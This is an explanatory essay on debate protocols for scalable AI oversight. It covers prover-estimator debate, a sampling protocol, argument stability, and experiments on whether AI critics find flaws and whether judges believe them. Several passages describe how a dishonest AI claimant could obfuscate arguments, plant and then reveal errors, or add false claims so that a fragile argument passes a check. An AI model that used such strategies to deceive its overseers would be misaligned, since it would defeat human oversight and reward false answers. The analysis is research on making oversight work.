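The main drawback of the rule is the length of the record. In the code-review example, the system that submitted the pull request (a proposed code change) had to defend only the function that the reviewer questioned. Under the new rule, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. It would have to record the library version used for every call, because it couldn't know which one the reviewer would doubt. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice" compared with a debate that focuses on a small part of the argument.

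The extra work of writing out every step grows quickly when explanations have layers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full record has a million steps, while a debate that expands only the disputed step needs 2,000. With five layers, the full record has 10¹⁵ steps and the debate needs 5,000. But the debate, unlike the full record, lets a dishonest claimant obfuscate.

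This requirement therefore makes debate impractical for some of the problems that first made it attractive. To defend a count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the claimant would have to write out about 2⁵⁰ steps, which would fill about a million gigabytes at one byte per step. An objector would have to repeat the whole calculation.

Other arguments, such as those that rest on an expert's intuition, may have no written form that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful AI system may be able to do polynomial-time computations that have no human-checkable record of polynomial length. They describe a key limitation of their approach, which is that the debaters must be able to produce reasoning that people could have verified with enough care. Their model also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately how a person would judge any step. Li, Xun and colleagues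 (2026) say in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that doubly-efficient debate works for debaters with limited computing power but solves a narrower class of problems.

Within that class, the requirement works well for contracts, because a person could judge each passage and a model could justify each one in writing. It works poorly for a months-long research project if the reasons for its many small decisions were never explicit.

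### Removing the objector

If the claimant has to produce a complete record anyway, the judge might not need an objector. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that this is possible for some computations. They sought an alternative partly because debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. In one of their protocols, the claimant commits to all the human answers it relied on and uses cryptography to prove that the claimed result follows from them. The judge then has people check a random sample of the answers.

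This works if the result is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers can't change it. If errors in 1% of the answers can't change the result, a claimant has to falsify more than 1% of them to prove a false result. A random sample of 300 answers would then miss every false one less than 5% of the time. If the result depends on every answer being right, one false answer among a million can change it, and the judge would have to check nearly all of them to reliably find it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with a single claimant can work efficiently for every computation that consults an outside source such as human judgement.

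In another protocol from Chen and colleagues, the judge checks only one answer, but the outside source must behave like a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put in that form, but there is no obvious way to do the same for a person's opinions. In all of their protocols, the judge also has to start with a description of the computation the claimant is supposed to carry out. They leave open how to verify a task that people don't know how to do.

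## Requiring the claimant to settle doubts that neither side can resolve

In classic debate, the objector may have to guess where the error is when an argument is too long to write out in full. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the debate short but shift this burden to the claimant. The objector assigns each sub-claim a probability of being true, and the claimant has to say which probability is wrong and in which direction. If neither debater can locate a flaw, the objector wins.

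Code review shows why this is easier for the objector. Spotting a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from the structure where bugs are likely. Brown-Cohen and Irving imagine a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, though the programmer, like the reviewer, may not know where they are. The reviewer can still give low probabilities to the claims that the function works. The programmer then needs tests good enough to show that those probabilities are too low.

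### The rules of prover-estimator debate

The debaters agree in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the claim is true if all of its sub-claims are true" or "if most of them are". The debate then goes as follows:

1. The claimant says whether the original claim is true, and the objector gives a probability that it is.
2. The claimant says whether the objector's probability is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the claim into sub-claims.
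3. The objector says how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is, which also gives a probability for each sub-claim on its own.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and the combining rule turns it into a verdict on the claim. The claimant gains if the verdict differs from the objector's earlier probability in the direction the claimant named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
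5. The claimant picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. In the last round, the judge's decision on the remaining claim replaces the random draw.

Suppose the objector gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, and the claimant says this is too low. The claimant gains 0.7 if the verdict is "true" and loses 0.3 if it is "false". The objector's score is the negative of the claimant's.

Later rounds have more weight. In a debate with three levels of splitting and a factor of 4 between rounds, the judge's round has a weight of 1, and the rounds before it have weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. The claimant can also earn an opening reward of 1/256 when its answer matches a random draw from the objector's first estimate. The growing weights protect an honest claimant from a lying objector. The objector can underrate a true claim and then give the sub-claims probabilities that fit the lie,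 but eventually it has to give an accurate probability or go before the judge. The claimant then gains more than it lost in all the earlier rounds combined.

### What happens to an obfuscated argument

Suppose the claimant splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. In classic debate, the objector would have a one in ten chance of picking it. Here, the objector says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that all ten are equally likely to be it, which gives each a 90% probability of being true. These probabilities are consistent with the objector's earlier estimate that the whole claim is false, so the claimant gains nothing from comparing them.

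The claimant now has to pick a sub-claim and say whether the objector's probability for it is too high or too low. If it says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Adding a second layer of the same method doesn't help, because the objector's probabilities will then usually be off by only one in a hundred. In the RSA-2048 debate, the objector no longer has to factor the number. It can say that each half of the range is equally likely to contain the factor, and the claimant can only guess which way that is wrong.

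This works only because the claimant doesn't know where its own error is. If it did, it could pick the false sub-claim, say that 90% is too high, and gain 0.9 from the judge's round. An honest claimant in the three-level debate above may earn only 1/256, so a claimant that could hide errors from the objector would do better by planting and then revealing them than by telling the truth. Irving wrote in the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen that, in general, the objector has to know what the claimant knows. He expects this to hold when the two are similar models and the objector can see the claimant's context or reasoning, but not when the claimant is a much stronger or very different model.

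### Completeness, soundness and stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. The first, completeness, is that an honest claimant can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if it can correctly answer every sub-claim it raises and its arguments are stable. Here d is the number of levels and ρ measures how fragile an argument may be. This holds against any objector, even one with unlimited computing power.

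The second, soundness, is that lying doesn't pay on average. Whatever strategy the claimant uses, there is an objector that can limit its average payoff to

P(the claimant's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the objector can shrink by doing more computation. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest claimant earns at least 0.0039 per debate. One that gives the right answer 70% of the time earns at most 0.0027 plus the margin. A developer can therefore tell from the claimant's average payoff whether training has worked, but would need a lot of debates to measure so small a difference, since the judge's round alone can be worth almost a full point.

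An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each sub-claim, taken by itself, has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, however the errors are related. This definition comes from the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in the original definition. An argument with ten parts that all have to be true has ρ = 10. The objector in the example above gave each part only a 10% chance of being wrong, but arranged the errors so that the conclusion was certain to be false.

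Without stability, a lying objector can exploit the same arrangement. Suppose a claim is true and rests on 100 steps that all have to hold. The objector says the claim is false because exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. On that account, each step is 99% likely to be correct. The claimant knows that all 100 steps are correct but can earn only 0.01 by saying so, the gap between 99% and the judge's "true". In a one-level debate with ρ set to 4, an honest claimant with a stable argument would earn at least 0.0625.

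Soundness doesn't require stability. A model that lies using fragile or obfuscated arguments still gets close to zero reward on average, so when stability fails, the developer loses useful answers but doesn't start rewarding false ones.

### What the objector has to do, in theory and in training

The objector no longer searches for flaws, but it has to produce probabilities that the claimant can't tell apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the effort this takes as comparable to the claimant's. Their bound on the size of the objector's computation is proportional to

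q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where q is the number of sub-claims per split and n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so each split has to be small. The margin η also has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), or it will swamp the reward for honesty. With q = 3, d = 3, ρ = 4 and a margin one tenth of that reward, the expression comes to about 90 billion operations per bit of the question, and any of them may include a call to the claimant. This is an upper limit, and a trained model might need far less.

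The proof also doesn't provide a way to build the objector. It starts with an uninformed objector and adjusts its probabilities whenever the claimant could distinguish them from the truth. The number of adjustments is limited, so a fairly small objector must exist. But each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure, and training would have to find such an objector by other means.

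The only attempt so far to train models on these rules had little success. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Both debaters started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, acted as the judge. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with the objector updated every round and the claimant every fifth round, because the theory assumes an objector that has adapted to the claimant's current strategy. The objector's accuracy stayed at around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The claimant barely changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no steady improvement.

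A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the objector gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%, even though it had access to the passage. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, though they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They kept the debates shallow and never tested an obfuscated argument. They also trained the objector directly on the judge's labels for sub-claims, whereas in the protocol the judge rules on only one claim per debate. These results are weak evidence about whether models that can already split up a problem sensibly could learn the game.

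### Sampling instead of estimating

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of problems and gives the objector an easier job, because the objector never has to work out, or even estimate, which answers are false. The claimant splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. The objector can then show that the argument is more fragile than an agreed limit allows, in which case the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the objector picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that depend only on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. At the bottom level, the judge decides whether the claimant's last answer is right.

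Their example is an AI agent that does social science research and claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The judge will accept this if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the claimant says that 66 of them meet this standard. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers meet it, so the claimant is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An objector who checks one of the 66 at random then has a chance of at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, of finding one that fails the standard.

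Now suppose the claimant says that 50 papers support the assumption. That is still a majority, but one wrong paper would overturn it. An objector who checks one paper at random may have only a 2% chance of finding the error, and has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

### Defining ρ

Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any combining rule. A set of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing the claimant's answers to all of them, and to no others, would change the conclusion. For example, when the claimant says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive set.

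In a game of hide-and-seek, the claimant picks a sensitive set to be wrong about, and the objector picks one sub-claim to check. The objector wins if that sub-claim is in the set. If both play optimally, the objector wins with probability 1/ρ. Each side's best strategy is the solution to a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints.

For the hider, give each sensitive set S a weight w(S) of zero or more. Then

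ρ = the largest possible total of w(S), if for every sub-claim the weights of the sets that contain it add up to at most 1.

Dividing these weights by ρ turns them into probabilities for choosing a set, and no sub-claim is then wrong with a probability above 1/ρ. For the seeker, give each sub-claim i a weight t(i) of zero or more. Then

ρ = the smallest possible total of t(i), if in every sensitive set the weights of the members add up to at least 1.

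The objector should pick each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. The second program is called the dual of the first, and by a standard theorem both have the same answer.

The seeker can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 papers a weight of zero, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Every sensitive set contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weights add up to at least 1. The hider can reach the same total by spreading its weight evenly over all the sets of 17, so ρ is exactly 66/17. Li and colleagues use fractions instead of whole papers (two thirds of the papers claimed true, one sixth of them wrong) and get ρ = 4.

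This is the same ρ as in the definition of stability. An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

The table shows how quickly ρ rises as the majority shrinks. The last column gives ρ³, which determines the number of checks needed for a three-level argument like this one.

| Papers the claimant says support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest that must be wrong if the claim is false | ρ | ρ³ |
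|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | 16,581 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

With ρ rounded to 4, a two-thirds majority needs on the order of 64 checks, while a bare majority needs 125,000. Checking every paper at every level would take 970,299 checks.

### Why the objector catches a lie

If the claimant is defending a false answer, it must have answered at least one sub-claim wrongly, because the combining rule turns correct answers into a correct conclusion. Correcting all of its wrong answers would change the conclusion, so they form a sensitive set. The seeker's weights on that set add up to at least 1. The weights on all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, since otherwise the objector would already have won by showing that the argument is too fragile. So the objector picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

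If it does, the claimant starts the next level defending a false answer, and the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the claimant has either already lost or is defending a false answer in front of the judge, with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d)

With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so a liar might win as many as 98.4% of its debates. Catching it at least 95% of the time could take 192 debates on the same question, and the judge may have to decide each one. The objector's burden is therefore kept low partly by using more of the judge's time.

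Mistakes by the judge make this worse. The proof assumes that the judge is always right. If the judge gets one decision in twenty wrong, an honest claimant loses 5% of its debates, and a liar that the objector catches only one time in 64 loses about 6.4%. Training would have to rely on a difference of 1.4 percentage points. A developer could increase the penalty for being caught by having the claimant put up a stake, but honest claimants would then also lose more when the judge makes a mistake.

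Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two other ways. Their guarantee applies to every question, while the earlier one applies only on average across questions. Honest play is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, as long as the claimant has a stable argument. In prover-estimator debate, the objector's best strategy depends on the claimant's, possibly in complicated ways, so a developer has to keep retraining the objector as the claimant changes. A dominant strategy should be easier to learn, but nobody has yet reported training models with the new protocol.

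### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. Suppose a checker can see the claimant's entire tree of sub-claims, which has d levels, and may ask for m human judgements about the claims at the bottom. If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, there is a set of these judgements that would reverse the conclusion if flipped, but the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of touching it. The hider's weights show how to find this set. A checker that never touches it can't tell whether the conclusion is true or false. To be right 95% of the time whether the conclusion is true or false, the checker needs at least 0.9ρ^d judgements. With three levels, that is 58 judgements when ρ is 4 and 112,500 when ρ is 50.

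The checker in this proof stands for the judge and an honest objector working together, so the objector's predictions of what a person would say count towards the total. That is why the result doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge makes only one decision and the objector goes through the full record.

The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, since a tree containing the same question 99 times would need only one answer. The second, more important assumption is that human judgement is a black box, which the debaters can question but can't look inside. Classical interactive proofs get much stronger results by using the internal structure of the computation they verify. Doing the same here would require being able to "read the code" of a person's judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.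 They suggest that a better protocol might instead exploit the limits on the claimant's computing power, because the objector can solve the same problems as the claimant.

Protocols without an objector have the same limit. Chen and colleagues' protocols work when no small fraction ε of wrong human answers can change the result, and Li and colleagues show that this condition keeps ρ to roughly 1/ε or less. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) have since given a more efficient way to check such computations. The verifier saves a snapshot of the claimant, asks it one question, restores the snapshot and asks another, so the claimant can't adjust its answers to fit earlier questions unless it can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of human judgement, the verifier needed a median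 of about 76 of the classifier's answers to check computations that used up to 67 million. But the number of answers needed still grows in proportion to 1/ε, so results that a very small fraction of wrong answers could change still take many answers to check.

### Who loses under these rules

Honest claimants lose out when their true arguments are fragile. With the limit on ρ set to 4, a claimant who truthfully reports that 66 of 99 papers support its claim can win, while one who truthfully reports 65 loses at once, because ρ is then 65/16, or just over 4. This gives the second claimant a reason to lie. If it adds one paper that doesn't support the claim, its argument passes the fragility test, and the objector has only a one in 66 chance of picking that paper. The claimant's final answer is still correct in this case, but the rule has rewarded it for making a false statement.

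The worst case is an argument in which every part has to be right. Its ρ is the number of parts, so sampling saves nothing over checking everything. Most mathematical proofs are like this, and so are the contracts that motivated some of the work on debate, since a contract with 200 passages is right only if all 200 are. Some of the claims that matter most for safety also have this structure. If an AI agent says its 1,000 functions contain no sabotage, its argument has ρ = 1,000 even if the claim is true.

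Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes argued that this had been the difficulty all along, since a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She doesn't think prover-estimator debate solves the examples her team published. She is right that the new default rule doesn't rescue the honest argument that RSA-2048 is composite, if that argument depends on a long chain of lemmas. But a limit on ρ does give guidance on which arguments to accept, unlike the earlier advice to reject anything suspicious.

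Li and colleagues defend the restriction as natural, saying that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and collapses if a single judgement changes. That seems fair for a literature review, where a majority of 50 papers to 49 is poor evidence. It is less convincing for a contract or a security review, where the conclusion is fragile because of the claim itself, not because the claimant argued badly.

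Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most questions fall into two groups. A proof checker like Lean could handle claims that depend precisely on every step, such as theorems, and debate could handle claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. But a contract has no formal proof that all its clauses are fair, so it would fall into neither group, and its drafter would have to go back to writing out every step.

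A claimant can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by adding evidence. A programmer, for example, can supply enough tests that the case for the code survives doubts about any one of them. If each claim has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, the claimant can replace the claim with a majority vote over the evidence. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and wrongly assuming that it is affects safety as well as usefulness. If 66 studies reused the same mislabelled dataset, each might report its analysis accurately, and the judge would still accept a false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge shown just three pieces of evidence could reliably tell if they were independent.

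The earlier proposal to have the objector set test questions would help honest claimants in a different way, by letting them show that they can solve the kind of sub-problem their argument depends on. The judge would then have a reason to trust a long chain of such solutions. But fair tests are hard to create. One idea was to reverse the condition that a solution to a real problem has to meet, so that anything that fails to solve the original problem solves the new one. But reversing "find a path shorter than this" gives "find a path at least this long", and while computers can find the shortest path between two points quickly, nobody knows an efficient way to find the longest, so an honest claimant that had solved the original problem would fail the test.

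Nobody has measured how often true claims have stable arguments, so it is unknown how many honest claimants would lose under these rules. In a comment on the same post, Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, suggested a way to start. Two debaters who can see a textbook proof would argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, in front of a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so checking the steps wouldn't settle the question, and the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau added that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

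## Whether AI critics find flaws and whether judges believe them

Classic debate and doubly-efficient debate both need an objector that can find flaws and a judge who will accept what it finds. A fabrication can therefore survive if the objector misses the flaw or the judge doesn't believe the objector.

The difference matters for deciding who should bear the burden of refutation. Giving the objector more computing power is a waste if the judge ignores its objections, and a more careful judge helps little if the objector hasn't found the flaw. The two failures also compound. If an objector finds the flaw in 80% of false arguments and the judge accepts 80% of those objections, the claimant still wins 36% of the debates in which it is wrong.

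### Breaking wrong programs

Researchers can test flaw-finding by itself using computer programs, because a critic can prove a program wrong with a single input on which it fails. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 wrong programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each one, a model saw the problem and the wrong program and had to write code that printed a legal input on which the program would give a wrong answer. A computer then ran the wrong program and a correct one on that input and compared the results.

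OpenAI's o3-mini did best, breaking 29 of the programs (8.9%). Sinha and colleagues estimate that the same model could have solved 48.7% of the problems from scratch. Letting the models run code before they answered made little difference. It raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% but lowered o3-mini's from 8.6% to 6.8%. Showing o3-mini a correct solution raised its rate only to 9.3%. An objector can therefore know the right answer and still be unable to show where a wrong one fails, like the honest debaters in the physics experiments.

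Comparing 48.7% with 8.9% probably overstates the gap. The first figure comes from the model's contest rating, not from having it attempt the problems. The second comes from programs that Sinha and colleagues picked for being hard to break. They gave priority to programs that had passed every official test and failed only when another contestant found a counterexample, and they threw out 58 programs that random inputs could break. So they were comparing typical problems with unusually subtle mistakes.

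They threw out another 21 programs whose authors had deliberately planted an error that appeared only if the input contained one particular, unlikely number. Random testing would almost never trigger such an error, but a person reading the code could easily see it. The remaining programs presumably contained honest mistakes. The benchmark therefore measures how hard it is to find subtle errors, but not how hard a claimant could make the search if it tried.

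### How far later models have closed the gap

Later models do far better on similar tests. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,046 faulty programs from the benchmark in *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which was built from another contest site. All the programs had passed the standard tests before a user of the site broke them. GPT-5.5 broke 77% of them, with one attempt at each and no tools. In the 2025 benchmark, the two best models each succeeded on about 4% of the programs of this kind.

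The two tests use different programs, so some of the improvement may come from easier programs. But GPT-5.5 also broke 92% of the faulty programs for the harder problems in a set from 2026 contests. For competition programs, at least, most of the weakness that Sinha and colleagues found is gone. It is less clear whether refuting is now easier than solving, because answering that would require each model's solve rate on the same problems.

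Deng and colleagues also recorded whether each model called a program faulty, which takes much less work than breaking it. The first two columns of figures below are for the 1,046 programs that had passed the standard tests. The cost is an average over all the programs in the study and covers only the text the model wrote.

| Model | Called the program faulty | Broke the program | Cost per program checked |
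|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 77.0% | $0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.7% | 67.1% | $1.13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 57.3% | $0.26 |
| Arbiter (trained for this task, with tools) | 83.4% | 50.7% | $0.0045 |
| Qwen3.6-35B (without tools) | 87.6% | 10.9% | $0.0011 |

GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen model called about the same share of programs faulty, but GPT-5.5 could prove a fault seven times as often. The Qwen model was mostly guessing. In the harder 2026 set, where two thirds of the programs were faulty, its verdicts were right 64.6% of the time, so it would have done slightly better by calling every program faulty. A judge who accepted claims of faults without counterexamples would have rewarded both models about equally.

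The same problem came up when Deng and colleagues trained Arbiter, a model based on Qwen. At first they rewarded it only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could do well by guessing, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. They then cut the reward for correctly calling a program faulty to 0.05 and gave 0.75 for an input that broke it. With tools, the trained model broke 50.7% of the programs that had passed the standard tests, up from 31.5% before training.

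The model could not always demonstrate a flaw it had found. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's written diagnoses. When the diagnosis was correct, the input the model gave as a counterexample broke the program 71.6% of the time.

### What a refutation costs in money and time

These are some of the few figures on the cost of refutation. Dividing the cost of a check by each model's success rate across all the faulty programs gives about 36 cents per broken program for GPT-5.5, $1.50 for Claude Opus 4.8 and less than one cent for Arbiter. The true costs are higher, because these estimates exclude the cost of the text the models read and the computers that ran their tests. Sinha and colleagues also list a cost for each model, but without a unit.

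None of this shows how much effort it takes to refute a fabrication compared with producing one. Contestants wrote the programs on the two contest sites, and nobody recorded how long that took. Sinha and colleagues warn that AI-generated work, such as entire research papers, could overwhelm people's capacity to refute it. They cite Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it.

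Checking an objector's counterexample can be very quick. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a short Python program checks each proposed counterexample to a false mathematical statement in tens of milliseconds. But the check for contest programs needs a correct program to compare with, which a judge in a real debate usually won't have. The judge would have to work out the right output for the objector's input. That may be manageable for the 66% to 89% of Arbiter's legal inputs that were smaller than a kilobyte, but it would be hopeless for the 7% to 24% that were at least a megabyte.

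### Finding errors in mathematics

One counterexample is also enough to refute a mathematical claim about every object of some kind. For example, the absolute value function refutes the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, because it is continuous but has a corner at zero. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to propose counterexamples and another to prove in Lean that they work.

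To get enough practice problems, the team took true theorems and deleted one condition from each. If a theorem says that H₁ and H₂ together imply C, deleting H₁ leaves the claim that H₂ alone implies C, which may be false. A counterexample must satisfy H₂ but not C. It must also violate H₁, since otherwise it would contradict the original theorem. The team gave some reward for proving that H₁ fails, so that the models got feedback even on problems they couldn't finish. This method produced about 575,000 problems.

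The team then tested the models on 1,058 problems based on counterexample textbooks. The trained pair solved 222 on the first try and 302 within nine tries. The best existing model solved 127 on the first try and 224 within nine. DeepSeek-R1, the best general-purpose model tested, solved 61 on the first try. All the comparison models date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the problems contain inaccuracies, so a perfect score may be impossible. The second model often ignored the counterexample it had received and tried to prove something else, so the system sometimes failed to demonstrate a flaw.

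An objector can't use a counterexample when a proof is wrong but its theorem is true, and instead has to point to a gap in the reasoning and show that it matters. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports a small test of this skill, using 17 proofs in which reviewers for a machine learning conference had found a flaw and 13 that reviewers had called correct. GPT-5.6 Sol read each proof and rated the severity of its worst problem from 0 to 10. It rated 12 of the 17 flawed proofs and 2 of the other 13 at 5 or higher. Given one proof of each kind, it would rate the flawed one as worse 81% of the time.

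According to the model's prompt, every proof had some problem, so the test measured whether the model could tell serious flaws from minor ones. This is hard for models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report for a family of open models, introduces a benchmark of issues in research mathematics papers and notes that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos because either may involve only a couple of symbols. In a debate, an objector that makes this mistake would waste the judge's time on a flaw that doesn't affect the conclusion.

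Models can also find errors that experts have missed. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the 350 problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people also reviewed the problems, Epoch revised 135 and removed 12, or 42% in total. These figures don't show how many of the AI's flags were right, but they suggest that the benchmark did have widespread errors.

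Critics are harder to test on research proofs, because somebody has to establish where the errors are. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a benchmark of only 16 AI-written proofs, 13 of them flawed. Two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs in each problem set, and together the referees identified 24 errors. With so few examples, one or two proofs can noticeably change a model's score. The evidence that AI critics can find flaws is strong for competition programs but much weaker for the long, informal arguments that debate would have to handle.

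### When an objection helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a weaker judge benefits from hearing an objector. A claimant model wrote an answer to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. The objector, a copy of the same model, decided for itself whether to agree. The judge saw the problem and the answer and had to say whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also ruled on answers after hearing only the claimant, a set-up that researchers call consultancy.

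The researchers ran the experiment with five pairs of models, on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. They also read samples of the judges' rulings to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, claimant only | Judge checked for itself, with objector |
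|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, since accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning. The gain depended partly on the prompt, and for the first pair it fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

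In the three successful pairs, removing the rebuttals that followed the objector's first critique left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, replacing the objector with a second claimant didn't produce the same gain, so the extra computing power wasn't what helped there. These results support using a single critique, which the judge then checks. But the models weren't learning from the verdicts, and a claimant trained on them might find ways to write answers that survive a single critique.

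### Separating a missed flaw from a disbelieved one

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the objector is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the objector's statement as something to check. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so it is impossible to tell from only these five pairs how much each condition matters.

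They describe the two failures as failures to use the objector's signal. That seems too strong, because there was hardly any signal to use. The objector was slightly less accurate than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and 0.7 points more accurate in the smaller Qwen pair, so even a judge that adopted all the objector's opinions would have gained almost nothing. The fall in checking is still worrying. When gpt-oss-20B heard an objector, it mostly summarised the two sides' arguments and stopped working through the problem, so it might well have ignored a good objection too. A better experiment would give the same strong objections to judges that check and judges that don't.

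In each successful pair, the judge's score was within 3 points of the objector's own score. The judge was using nearly everything the objector offered, so most of the remaining errors were ones the objector had made first, mainly by agreeing with wrong answers and only rarely by inventing flaws. For these models, the developer would gain more from a better objector than from a better judge.

Every debater in the study was also better at assessing answers than at producing them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when they only had to agree or disagree with an answer. Agreeing or disagreeing is much easier than producing a counterexample, and a model can get half of such questions right by guessing, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 2025 counterexample results. A model may be good at detecting that something is wrong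 long before it can prove it. An objector in that position would do better under prover-estimator debate than under classic debate.

### When the truth is available but the judge resists it

Carro and colleagues ran debates that come closer to isolating judges' beliefs. They assigned one debater a true statement and the other a false one, on topics such as supersonic aircraft, and the facts were probably in the debaters' training data. The honest side didn't have to search for the truth, but it still had to work out how to answer its opponent. About half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge had at most 600 words to read.

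The rise in human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one of five experiments, which had 507 participants in total. When people heard from a single AI advocate, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. Hearing an opponent therefore seems to have helped people reject falsehoods.

A developer that can pay for more judges can avoid some of the errors that people still made after a debate. Carro and colleagues regrouped the individual answers into small panels and took a majority vote in each. The panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with each other (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it). A developer could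 also keep only the verdicts of people who were at least 85% confident. Of those verdicts, 75% were right, but the developer would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from debate than people did. Gemma's result is harder to explain this way, because the debates led it to abandon answers it had got right by itself.

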